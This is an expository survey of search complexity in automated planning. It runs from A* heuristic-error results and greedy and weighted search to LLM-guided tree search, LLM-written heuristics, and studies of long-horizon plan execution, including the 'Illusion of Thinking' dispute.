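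The starting state also has an *f* of 46. Because the heuristic is admissible, this shows before any search that a 47-step plan is at most one step too long. All five million expansions serve to rule out a 46-step plan. Helmert and Röger write that the main difficulty in optimal planning is proving that no shorter plan exists, not finding the optimal plan. Hansen and Zhou's anytime version of weighted A* takes advantage of this by finding a plan quickly and then searching for better ones. Whenever the user stops it, it can bound how far its best plan is from the optimum by comparing the plan's cost with the smallest *f* on the open list.

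Helmert and Röger prove a result similar to the GRIPPER one for a family of lift problems, in which passengers wait on every floor except the bottom one and all want to go to the bottom. With an error of 4, A* must expand almost every state. In Blocksworld, they consider a tower whose top block has to move to the base. With an error of 1, A* must expand 5 states for a tower of three blocks and 2,605,384 for one of fourteen. Helmert and Röger built both sets of problems to show this effect, and average problems may be easier. In the competition's own problems, the measured counts confirm exponential growth for the lift domain but are less conclusive for Blocksworld and LOGISTICS.

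Helmert and Röger also note that the result applies only to A* and other methods that expand states one at a time and rely solely on an admissible heuristic to avoid work. It does not cover symbolic search, which handles whole sets of states at once, or SAT planning, which turns the question of whether a plan of a given length exists into a logical formula. It also does not cover planners that exploit symmetry. The balls in GRIPPER are interchangeable, so a planner that uses this symmetry has to track only how many are in each room, and can solve problems of any size in low-order polynomial time. The exponential work therefore comes from the search method, since GRIPPER itself is easy even when the plan must be as short as possible. In 2007, however, planners had few general ways to find and use such symmetries automatically.

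### Planners that accept any plan

Satisficing planners don't have to prove that their plans are optimal. FF, a planner by Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel, solves all twenty standard GRIPPER problems in a few milliseconds. Helmert and Röger report that two leading optimal planners could each solve at most eight of them within reasonable limits, and that blind search also solved those eight quickly.

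FF's main method runs a breadth-first search from the current state, looking one step away, then two, and so on, until it finds a state with a smaller *h*. It moves there, discards the alternatives and starts again. In GRIPPER it always finds an improvement close by, so it settles on one order for the balls and never examines the others. If an improvement is never more than *k* steps away, each search takes at most about *b*<sup>*k*</sup> expansions, which is a modest number if *k* is small and doesn't grow with the size of the problem.

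Hoffmann studied 30 domains to find where this fails, using the length of a shortest plan for the simplified problem as the heuristic. He looked for three kinds of obstacle. A local minimum is a region whose neighbouring states all have a higher *h*, so the planner must first seem to move away from the goal. A plateau, which Hoffmann calls a bench, is a region where *h* is the same in every state, so the heuristic gives no direction. An unrecognised dead end is a state from which no plan exists, although the simplified problem still has one. For example, a lorry may have two trips to make but only enough fuel for one. In the simplified problem, driving never uses up the fuel, so the heuristic gives a short distance to a goal that the lorry can't reach.

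Hoffmann found no unrecognised dead ends in 24 of the 30 domains. In 17 of those 24, the number of steps needed to escape a local minimum has a limit that doesn't depend on problem size, and 13 of the 17 have no local minima. In 12 of the 17, the same is true of plateaus. FF's search would take polynomial time in these 12 domains if it had the exact heuristic, but computing that heuristic is NP-hard, so FF uses an approximation. Experiments suggest that the approximation keeps most of the favourable properties in many domains.

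In the remaining domains, the escape distance can grow with the size of the problem, or the planner can enter a dead end without warning. Blind search inside a plateau or a local minimum then becomes exponential again.

Increasing the weight in weighted A* can slow the search, though many users assume that it makes the search faster and that greedy search is the fastest of all. Wilt and Ruml (2012), in *When does Weighted A\* Fail?*, compared ten domains, drawn from standard puzzles and navigation problems, and found that the assumption held in six. In the other four, a moderate weight reduced the number of expansions but a very large one raised it again, and in two of these greedy search expanded more states than A* did.

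Greedy search needs the heuristic to put states in the right order, and the size of the heuristic's error doesn't measure that. An estimate that is always a tenth of the true distance has an error of 90 per cent but still leads greedy search straight to the goal. TopSpin, a puzzle in which the player sorts a ring of numbered disks by reversing a short stretch of it, shows the same thing. When each move reversed three disks, the heuristic's average error was 21 per cent and greedy search worked well. When each move reversed four, the average error was 20 per cent and greedy search did worse than A*. The correlation between *h* and the number of steps to the goal was 0.59 in the first version and only 0.28 in the second.

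The correlation doesn't always predict how well greedy search will do. In one navigation domain, *h* was almost unrelated to the number of steps, but greedy search did no worse than the best weighted search because *h* had a correlation of 0.95 with the remaining cost.

A heuristic that is better for A* can therefore be worse for greedy search. *Effective Heuristics for Suboptimal Best-First Search* (Wilt and Ruml, 2016) shows this on Tower of Hanoi with twelve disks and four pegs, starting from random positions. One heuristic used a pattern database for the eight largest disks. Another added a second database for the four smallest, which brought the estimates closer to the true distances. The addition cut the average number of nodes A* expanded from 4.6 million to 2.2 million, but raised the average for greedy search from 771 to 36,023. With the first database alone, moving the small disks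 out of the way leaves *h* unchanged. There are only 256 ways to arrange them, so greedy search soon finds one that lets a large disk make progress. With both databases, moving the small disks out of the way raises *h*, which creates local minima.

### Unequal costs

So far every action has cost the same. In real problems, flying a plane costs far more than loading a parcel, and planners usually want the cheapest plan rather than the one with the fewest steps. In *Cost-Based Heuristic Search is Sensitive to the Ratio of Operator Costs*, Wilt and Ruml (2011) changed the cost of moves in the 15-puzzle, where the player slides fifteen numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame, but kept the moves and starting positions the same. When all moves cost the same, A* ran out of its 8 gigabytes of memory on 21 per cent of the puzzles. This rose to 48 per cent when the most expensive move cost 3.9 times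 as much as the cheapest, and to 66 per cent when the ratio was 15.

The tree calculation explains why. A single high-cost action can add a large error to the estimate. If the planner can then take actions that each cost only *δ*, every wrong step raises *f* by at most 2*δ*. An error of size *c* therefore lets the planner follow a wrong path for about *c*/(2*δ*) steps, and with *b* such actions in each state it generates at least *b*<sup>*c*/(2*δ*)</sup> extra states. Halving *δ* doubles the exponent. The number of extra states is smaller only if there are dead ends or the low-cost actions keep leading back to the same states.

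Greedy search and weighted A* can both fail when move costs vary widely. On one difficult puzzle, greedy search expanded 881 states when all moves cost the same and more than 1.1 million when moving a tile cost the square of its number. When the cost was the cube of the tile's number, neither greedy search nor weighted A* with any weight that Wilt and Ruml tried could solve all of the puzzles.

Their remedy was to estimate the number of steps remaining as well as the cost. A greedy search that used only the step estimate solved the cubed-cost puzzles in 0.01 seconds on average, but its plans had high costs. A method that used both estimates took about 0.04 seconds and found plans with less than a fifth of the cost. The problem hardly arose on grid maps, even with a wide range of costs, because neighbouring squares cost nearly the same and many routes lead to the same square.

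### Ties and memory

In the building, the planner chose between rooms B and D, which both had an *f* of 3. It took B because B had the smaller *h*, and wasted an expansion. Hansen and Zhou say it is well known that A* does best when it breaks ties this way. Fukunaga (2026) proves in *Expansion Counts under Standard A\* Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau* that the rule has no general advantage. He compares nine standard rules, each of which prefers low *h*, high *h* or neither, and then takes the oldest state, the newest or a random one. For any two of these rules, either can do better than the other by an arbitrarily large margin, depending on the problem.

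The effect can be large even on a small, simple grid map. Two rules that both preferred a low *h*, and differed only in taking the oldest or the newest of the states still tied, expanded 10 and 27 states. On a mirrored version of the map, the numbers were reversed. Fukunaga does find that the usual rule is the best possible when all actions cost the same and the heuristic is exact for the tied states near the goal.

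Tie-breaking affects only the states whose *f* equals the cost of the best plan. Helmert and Röger counted only states with a smaller *f*, which, as Fukunaga points out, A* has to expand under any tie-breaking rule. A different rule would therefore not reduce the 5,046,269 expansions in GRIPPER.

Such a search often runs out of memory long before it takes an unreasonable amount of time, because A* stores every state on its two lists. A planner that stores a million new states a second, at 100 bytes each, fills 8 gigabytes in 80 seconds. All the failures that Wilt and Ruml counted in the 15-puzzle were caused by running out of memory, and they cite a finding that A* needs at least 27 gigabytes to solve the ordinary version optimally. Helmert and Röger's table ends at 16 balls because larger problems didn't fit into 3 gigabytes. For 42 balls and a plan of 125 steps, their theorem gives about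 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> expansions with a heuristic error of 1. A machine that expanded a billion states a second would finish in 24 days, but storing the states at 100 bytes each would take about 200,000 terabytes.

A planner can save memory by repeating work. IDA\*, which Richard Korf introduced in 1985, follows one path at a time and turns back whenever *f* exceeds a limit (Zahavi, Felner and colleagues, 2014, *Predicting the Performance of IDA\*, using Conditional Distributions*). If it finds no goal, it raises the limit to the smallest *f* that exceeded it and starts again. It stores little more than the current path, so it can search the 15-puzzle, which has about 10<sup>13</sup> reachable states, on an ordinary computer.

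The repetition adds little work if each round is about ten times as large as the one before, because all the earlier rounds together are then only about a ninth the size of the last. With unequal action costs, however, the limit may rise by tiny amounts. In the worst case, each round adds a single state, and IDA* expands about *k*<sup>2</sup>/2 states where A* would expand *k*. Basic IDA* also keeps no list of visited states, so it searches every order of the same actions separately. In the GRIPPER problem with 16 balls, the robot can pick up the balls in 21 trillion different orders. With a heuristic error of 1, IDA* would have to try all of them to rule out a plan of 46 steps, while A* would expand five million states and need the memory to store them.

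## Search guided by a language model

In the previous section, a heuristic written by a programmer set the order of the search. A language model can set the order instead by proposing actions with a probability for each, scoring partial plans, or writing a heuristic as program code before the search starts. The first two methods run the model during the search, often at every node expansion. A model call takes far longer than an ordinary expansion, so a search that a classical planner would finish quickly can exceed its time budget when it relies on these calls.

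### Actions with probabilities

The probability that a language model gives to an action is the product of the probabilities it gives to the action's tokens. The probability of a sequence of actions, written π, is the product of the probabilities of its actions. If the model gives the right action a probability of 0.9 at each of two steps, the two-step plan has π = 0.81.

*Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) proves that a planner that always expands the most probable sequence first may never reach the goal. Suppose the planner starts at a fork where each side has a probability of ½. On the left is an endless corridor with only one way to go, so the sequence keeps its probability of ½ however long it gets. On the right, the path splits evenly at every step, so each two-step sequence has a probability of ¼. The planner keeps extending the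 left sequence forever and never expands the two-step sequences on the right, even if one of them reaches the goal.

Their remedy, Levin tree search, adapts a method that Leonid Levin published in 1973. The search expands the sequence with the smallest ratio *d*/π, where *d* is the number of steps. In the corridor this ratio rises from 2 to 4, 6 and 8. The two-step sequences on the right also have a ratio of 8, so the planner soon tries them.

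Orseau and colleagues prove that the number of expansions before the planner reaches a goal is at most *d*/π for the solution path. Let *c* be that value. When the planner reaches the solution, every sequence it has expanded has a *d*/π of at most *c*, so each sequence's length is at most *c* times its probability. Every expanded state lies on a path to one of the tips of the tree of expanded states, so the number of expansions is at most the total length of those paths. That total is at most *c* times the sum of the paths' probabilities, which can't exceed 1 because each state divides its probability among its successors.

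If the model gives the right action the same probability at every step, the bound is easy to work out:

| Steps in the plan | Right action has probability 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83 | 650 | 9,700 |
| 100 | 273 | 17,000 | 3.8 million |
| 200 | 1,500 | 5.7 million | 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> |
| 400 | 22,000 | 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>20</sup> |

At a hundred expansions a second, finding a 200-step plan takes at most 15 seconds if the language model gives each step of the plan a probability of 0.99, but the upper limit is about 90 years if it gives each step 0.9.

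The bound is also roughly the number of actions needed to run the model from the start repeatedly until it succeeds. With a 95 per cent chance of success at each step, a hundred-step plan takes about 170 attempts on average, or 17,000 actions. Levin tree search guarantees the bound instead of meeting it only on average, but the bound still grows exponentially with the length of the plan. No other way of ordering the search can avoid this growth in general. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) recounts a 2021 proof by Orseau and Lelis that for any policy there are problems on which every algorithm needs on the order of *d*/π expansions in the worst case.

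The bound on search work falls when the model gives correct actions a higher probability. If the chance of a wrong action at each step of a *d*-step plan is one in *d*, the whole path has a probability of about 37 per cent and the bound is only about 2.7*d*. This requires the model to give the correct action a probability of 99.5 per cent at each step of a 200-step plan, and 99.9 per cent for a 1,000-step plan. The linear bound resembles Pohl's result that search work stays linear if a heuristic's total error is constant.

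A single bad step can also make the bound too large to be useful. If the model gives the right action a probability of 0.99 at 199 steps and one in a million at the other, the bound rises from 1,500 to about 1.5 billion. If the model never proposes the right action at some step, that action has a probability of zero and there is no bound.

The bound counts only one solution path, so it is far too high when there are many. In the GRIPPER problem with 16 balls, for example, a model might always make a sensible move but choose among the balls at random. The balls can be picked up in 21 trillion different orders, so each complete plan has a tiny probability and the bound is at least 10<sup>15</sup>. But following the model's choices solves the problem on the first attempt, in 47 steps.

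Orseau and colleagues therefore also analyse repeated sampling. If each run stops after *D* steps, the expected number of expansions is at most *D* divided by the total probability of all solutions within that length. The method never succeeds if every solution is longer than *D*. Their second algorithm, Luby tree search, avoids having to guess *D* by varying the length of its runs in the pattern 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 8 and so on. Its bound is larger by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the original bound.

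Levin tree search can save work on such problems by skipping a state that it has already reached by a path at least as probable. In GRIPPER, this leaves no more than the ten million or so reachable states. With such skipping, the guarantee holds only if the probabilities depend on the current state alone. A language model whose input includes its earlier steps may give different probabilities in the same state, depending on the path that led there.

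Orseau and colleagues tested both algorithms on 1,000 computer-generated Sokoban levels. Their policy came from a neural network trained on the game by trial and error, and the results were competitive with those of a leading general-purpose planner. Planners that use a language model often get candidate actions by sampling several continuations from the same state. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026), most of these continuations are duplicates that lead to a few distinct answers. Its method measures how much the candidate actions differ in meaning to decide how many to expand. On mathematics, logic and planning benchmarks, it used up to 90 per cent fewer tokens than searches with a fixed budget per step, at comparable accuracy.

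### Scores for partial plans

A model can also score an action or a partial plan, much as a heuristic scores a state. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that step-by-step reasoning amounts to choosing whichever next action has the highest score, which they call a greedy policy. This policy commits to each action, unlike the greedy search of the previous section, which keeps its other options on a list and can return to them.

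Their tests use questions about a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. To find out where a film's director studied, for instance, an agent starts at the film, follows the link to its director and then the link to a university. Each question comes with a part of the graph that contains a valid path to the answer, and links always lead to the same place, so neither missing facts nor chance can explain a failure. For the main diagnosis Wang and colleagues kept the language model, the agent program and the scores the same, and changed only how the agent used the scores:

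- The greedy policy takes the action with the highest score.
- Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial paths, those with the highest total scores, and drops the rest.
- Lookahead simulates a few further steps after each candidate action and chooses by where they lead.

They also built traps, actions that score best at the current step but lead to a worse part of the graph. In the film example, a link to the university where a scene was shot could be a trap, because the question asks for a university.

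The results below include FLARE, a fourth method that Wang and colleagues developed. The last three columns give accuracy on three sets of questions, averaged over four language models and two agent programs.

| Method | Took a trap at the first step | Average step of the first error | Recovered after the first error | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy policy | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% |
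| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% |

Accuracy fell as questions required longer paths, but it fell more slowly with lookahead than with the greedy policy or beam search. Wang and colleagues then forced the first action. All the strategies did equally well when that action was correct, and all failed when it was a trap. Lookahead's advantage in these tests therefore came mainly from better first choices.

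FLARE uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go and chess. From the current state, it simulates many short sequences of actions, three steps long by default. The language model proposes a limited number of actions at each step, and FLARE next simulates the one with the largest *Q* + *c*√(log *N* / (*n* + 1)). *Q* combines the results of earlier simulations through that action, *n* is how often FLARE has tried it, *N* is the number of visits to the state, and *c* is a constant. The second term favours actions that FLARE has tried less often. The language model then compares and scores whole simulated sequences, and FLARE passes each score back to the actions that led there. FLARE carries out only the best first action, then plans again from the new state.

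FLARE running on LLaMA 8B, a small model, beat the greedy policy running on the much larger GPT-4o in five of the six combinations of question set and agent program, and trailed by 0.1 points in the sixth. FLARE also continued to improve as the token budget grew, while beam search and lookahead soon levelled off and the greedy policy gained almost nothing.

Much of this efficiency came from limiting the candidate actions in the search. FLARE reached 74.9 per cent accuracy with 21,000 tokens. When Wang and colleagues removed the limit, it needed 61,000 tokens to reach about the same accuracy. FLARE also reuses the scores of similar sequences, and without this it used 34,000 tokens with little change in accuracy. FLARE's remaining errors came mostly from exploring too little, looping or stopping too early.

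### Are language models greedy planners?

Wang and colleagues support their diagnosis with three propositions:

1. If a greedy policy prefers action *a* to action *b* in some state, there is an environment where it earns nothing and the best plan earns as much as one likes. It is enough to put the whole reward behind *b*.
2. Beam search has the same weakness at any fixed width. If it keeps *B* paths, an environment can offer more than *B* first actions and put the reward behind one that scores too low to survive.
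3. In some environments every policy based only on such scores earns nothing, while looking a single step ahead finds the best plan.

All three are worst-case results. The proofs use an environment in which the scores are misleading, and they don't assume that scores carry any information about later rewards. If the score were the exact distance to the goal, a greedy policy would never make a mistake. How often a greedy policy fails in practice therefore depends on how good its scores are, which the propositions don't address.

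Lookahead can fail in the same way over a longer horizon. A policy that simulates *k* steps can miss a large reward at step *k* + 1 and choose a wrong branch that has a small reward sooner. Looking far enough ahead to rule this out requires exponential computation, as blind search does. The lookahead policy in the third proposition also has information that the greedy policy lacks, because it simulates the true effects of its actions and adds up their true rewards.

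Strong language models may not choose greedily at all, since a chain of thought that follows an action's consequences before choosing it is a form of lookahead. Wang and colleagues define reasoning as a greedy policy, and they ran their main diagnosis on LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that is far weaker than the models now used as agents.

Their results with larger models give their view some support. On CWQ with one of the two agent programs, FLARE improved on the greedy policy by 11.2 points with LLaMA 8B and by 15.4 points with GPT-4o, so the advantage did not shrink with the stronger model. But GPT-4o also dates from 2024, before developers began to train models for long chains of thought on a large scale.

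Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests, however, that training can provide much of the benefit of explicit search, at least on the tasks they tested. These were set in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent acts through text commands. An agent without search succeeded in 61.3 per cent of tasks, compared with 66.7 per cent with beam search and 77.8 per cent with FLARE. A model that its developers had trained by trial and error to think before acting reached 77.4 per cent without building a search tree. Wang and colleagues credit this model with partial lookahead.

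The knowledge-graph questions are also a limited test of long-horizon planning, because their paths usually have only a few links. FLARE's three simulated steps can cover much of such a path, but only a small part of a 200-step plan. Simulation is easy in a graph because following a link changes nothing. To look ahead, a tool-using agent needs either actions it can undo or a reliable way to predict what its actions will do.

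### When a larger search gives worse answers

A search that relies on a model's scores works well only if those scores are accurate. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) compared tree search with generating several answers and picking the best one. On database queries and mathematical problems, tree search needed a scorer that was right at least 90 per cent of the time to outperform the simpler method.

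More search can reduce accuracy. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) studied a method modelled on AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go. A language model proposes the next line of a solution, and a second network estimates how likely the solution so far is to end correctly. The search repeatedly follows a promising path, adds new lines at its end and uses their estimates to update those of earlier lines on the path. It then chooses its next line at random, favouring the lines it has visited most. The researchers replaced the rules for choosing lines and called the new version ReSCALE. They tested both versions on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Game24, where the task is to make 24 from four numbers.

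| Problems | Tokens | AlphaZero-style search | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| GSM8K | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| GSM8K | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Game24 | 200–2,000 | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Game24 | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Game24 | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9% | 85.3% |

At the largest budget on GSM8K, the AlphaZero-style search did no better than generating 32 separate answers and taking the highest-scoring one. The second method used only 3,500 tokens and got 53.4 per cent right.

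Ugadiarov and colleagues examined searches that had ended in wrong answers and found that they had used most of their budget on a few branches and neglected the others. A larger budget made this imbalance worse, and the final choice then favoured the branches with the most visits.

ReSCALE divides its budget more evenly at the start. With eight candidate lines and 24 simulations, it gives each line one simulation and drops the worse half. It then gives the remaining four lines two simulations each, drops the worse two, and gives the last two lines four each. This procedure, called sequential halving, made the most difference. In a separate test on GSM8K, removing it lowered accuracy by 4.7 points from 60.1 per cent.

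These experiments used Llama 2 7B, a language model from 2023, so the accuracies are weak evidence about current models. Accuracy on Game24 dropped by only 1.4 points, slightly more than the typical variation of about one point between settings. The drop on GSM8K is clearer, at 3.1 points, but the repair has limited value, because ReSCALE gained half a percentage point when its budget more than doubled, which is within that variation.

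Some plans must also stay within a cost limit. Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Cost-Augmented Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Planning*, note that language models often treat all actions as equally costly or fail to stay within a strict budget. Their planner accounts for costs explicitly. It rejects over-budget plans early when the limit is tight, and can search for the lowest-cost plan when the limit is looser.

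A planner can also narrow its search as its budget runs down. The method in *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) chooses the next node at random, with a probability roughly proportional to the node's score raised to the power 1/*r*, where *r* is the fraction of the token budget or of the tool-call budget that remains, whichever is smaller. If two nodes have scores of 0.8 and 0.4, the method is twice as likely to choose the higher-scoring node when *r* is 1, and sixteen times as likely when *r* is 1/4. The search therefore explores widely at first and later concentrates on finishing its best line, which is sensible only if the scores are reliable by then.

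### Heuristics written as code

The third way uses the language model only before the search. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, gave a model the description of a planning domain, two example problems and the necessary details of a planning program. They also gave it example heuristics for two other domains and a list of common mistakes. They asked it to write a heuristic for the new domain in Python.

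They sent the same request 25 times for each domain and ran greedy search with each resulting heuristic on 99 training problems, with a five-minute limit per problem. They kept the heuristic that solved the most problems and broke ties by speed. Most of the benefit came from the first five candidates. DeepSeek R1, the best model they tested, wrote code that failed on every training problem 8.5 per cent of the time, but the selection discards that code. The 25 heuristics for one domain cost about 77 cents.

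The test had 90 new problems in each of eight domains, with a limit of 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. The table compares the selected DeepSeek R1 heuristics with three others. The first is the FF heuristic, the simplified-problem estimate that the FF planner uses. The second is the additive heuristic, which adds up separate estimates for the parts of the goal. It solved the most problems of the six hand-built heuristics that Corrêa and colleagues tested in Fast Downward, a leading planning system. The third is a heuristic that a statistical program learned from training problems in each domain.

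| Domain | FF, Python planner | Additive, Fast Downward | Learned, Fast Downward | DeepSeek R1, Python planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 24 | 44 | 72 | 66 |
| Childsnack | 17 | 29 | 31 | 22 |
| Floortile | 10 | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| Miconic | 74 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Rovers | 28 | 33 | 37 | 32 |
| Sokoban | 31 | 33 | 38 | 30 |
| Spanner | 30 | 30 | 73 | 70 |
| Transport | 29 | 51 | 28 | 59 |
| All 720 problems | 243 | 324 | 371 | 373 |

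The Python planner is a teaching program and much slower than Fast Downward, so the total for DeepSeek R1 probably understates the quality of its heuristics. On the other hand, the hand-built heuristics must work in any domain and use no training problems. The learned heuristic is a fairer comparison because it also specialises in one domain, and its total was almost the same as DeepSeek R1's.

The test problems were much larger than the training problems. In Blocksworld, the largest training problem had 29 blocks and the largest test problem had 488. The generated heuristics can handle the larger problems because they are general rules. For each misplaced block, the Blocksworld heuristic adds 1, plus 2 for every block on top of it, so a misplaced block with three others on top adds 7. The same few lines of code apply to any number of blocks.

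A bad heuristic from the language model can slow the search but can't produce an invalid plan, because the planning program works out the effects of every action itself and checks whether it has reached the goal. The model is called only before the search starts, so a long plan needs no more calls than a short one. In Miconic, a domain about lifts, the planner found plans of up to 1,500 steps with the DeepSeek R1 heuristic, but none longer than 800 with the FF heuristic.

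Spanner illustrates what knowledge about one domain can add. An agent walks down a one-way corridor, picks up spanners and must tighten the nuts at the end, using each spanner only once. If it walks past a spanner that it needs, it can no longer solve the problem. The simplified problem behind the FF heuristic has no such dead end, because in it the agent never leaves a place and never uses up a spanner. Each of the six hand-built heuristics in Fast Downward solved 30 of the 90 problems, the same number as blind search in the Python planner. DeepSeek R1 wrote a heuristic that assigns a different spanner to each nut and adds a large penalty if there aren't enough, and this heuristic solved 70. The heuristics from the other four language models that Corrêa and colleagues tried each solved only 30, so success depended heavily on the model.

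All eight domains come from a planning competition held in 2023, and some are much older. The models' training data may therefore have included text about them, and the models might do worse in a domain that nobody has written about. The gains were also uneven. In Floortile, the same planner solved more problems with the FF heuristic than with DeepSeek R1's. In Sokoban, the generated heuristic solved 30 problems and the best hand-built one solved 43.

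## Long plans written out by the model, with and without tools

A language model can also write out a whole plan, one action after another, without a search program. The plan can fail because the model reaches its token limit before the last step or because one of the steps is wrong. A larger token budget prevents wrong steps only if the model uses the extra tokens to check its work.

### Room and error

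In Tower of Hanoi, a model can write each move as three numbers for the disk, its starting peg and its destination peg, which takes about ten tokens with brackets and commas. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the plan, so ten disks take about 10,000 tokens, fifteen about 330,000 and twenty about 10 million. A model that can write 64,000 tokens can write out the plan for at most twelve disks, and doubling the limit adds only one more. Any reasoning the model writes first usually counts towards the same limit.

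Most plans that people want are much shorter. At ten tokens a step, a delivery plan of 1,000 steps takes 10,000 tokens, which fits easily. Space gets tight again if the model also writes down the state after every step. With 500 tokens per description, the same plan takes more than half a million.

Errors set a different limit. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened before, and a single wrong step ruins the plan. A plan of *n* steps is then entirely right with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. For even odds of success, the model needs an accuracy of 0.9931 per step on a plan of 100 steps and 0.9993 on a plan of 1,000. A plan ten times as long therefore requires an error rate about a tenth as large, which a model might reach by, for example, voting among several attempts at each step. For Tower of Hanoi, the two requirements are:

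| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the moves | Accuracy per move for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97.8% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 99.73% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 99.93% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 99.983% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 99.998% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10.5 million | 99.99993% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the longest plan that a model can complete at a chosen success rate *s*, which is about ln *s* / ln *p* steps, where *p* is the accuracy on each step. For a 50 per cent chance of success, an accuracy of 99 per cent allows 69 steps, 99.5 per cent allows 138 and 99.9 per cent allows 693. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.5 per cent therefore doubles the length of plan that the model can complete, though the difference looks negligible on a test of single steps. Requiring a 95 per cent chance of success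 cuts the limit at 99 per cent accuracy from 69 steps to five.

The formula assumes that accuracy never changes and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues therefore call it illustrative, and they ran experiments to measure how accuracy changes over a long run.

### Carrying out a plan that is already known

Sinha and colleagues wanted to separate planning from execution, or carrying out a plan. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one or more of the words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The words served as the plan and the list supplied all the necessary knowledge, so any mistake was in execution.

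The first tests used open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, both from 2025, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But after 15 turns, more than half of the runs by the best model, Qwen3-32B, contained a mistake. At a steady accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models went many more turns without a mistake than smaller ones, even among models that were nearly perfect on a single step.

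The accuracy of individual turns fell as the runs went on. This could be because models do worse with longer texts, or because the text contains their own earlier mistakes. To tell these apart, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns. When the record contained only correct answers, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone has some effect. But accuracy fell further with every increase in the share of wrong answers.

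They call this effect self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, which teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them. Larger models were no less prone to it. For a model that answers without reasoning, *p*<sup>*n*</sup> is therefore too high an estimate if *p* comes from a test of single steps.

Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before they answer, by contrast did not become less accurate when the record contained earlier mistakes. They could also carry out many more steps in a single turn. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 steps and GPT-5 more than 2,100 (all four models date from December 2024 to August 2025). If GPT-5's accuracy was constant,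 even odds of success over 2,100 steps would mean about 99.97 per cent accuracy per step.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models fail abruptly once a puzzle reaches a certain size. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could enlarge at will:

- Tower of Hanoi
- Blocks World, their version of Blocksworld
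- Checker Jumping, where red and blue pieces on a line must change places
- River Crossing, where actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested three models from early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. It compared the first two with versions that answer without long reasoning. Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model made 25 attempts at every puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move.

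On small puzzles, the versions without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized ones the reasoning models did better, and on large ones every model's accuracy fell to about zero. In Tower of Hanoi this collapse began at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. In River Crossing it mostly began at three pairs, where the first error came at about move 4 of a solution with only 11 moves. The models' reasoning grew longer with the size of the puzzle until shortly before the collapse, then became shorter even though most of the token budget remained. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same size when the prompt included the solution algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models lack general problem-solving ability beyond a certain complexity.

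*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short Comment dated 10 June 2025, blamed the design of the experiment. It pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, and that the original paper had included such puzzles and counted every attempt at them as a failure. For Tower of Hanoi, the Comment used the estimate of ten tokens a move to show that 64,000 tokens are enough for at most 12 or 13 disks, while the original tests had used more. It also cited a model's output that stopped with a remark about keeping the answer from getting too long.

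Lawsen then changed the form of the answer by asking four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a short Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. He also noticed that the Blocks World prompt required a solution with the fewest moves, while the simulator accepted any valid solution. Models that followed the prompt were therefore trying to solve an NP-hard problem, although solving an easy one would have earned full marks.

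The objection to River Crossing is decisive for the puzzles it covers. The argument that models lacked room to write out their solutions is much weaker, because the Comment concedes that most models collapsed before nine disks, even though solutions for up to 12 or 13 would fit. Lawsen suggests that the models misjudge how much they can write and stop too soon.

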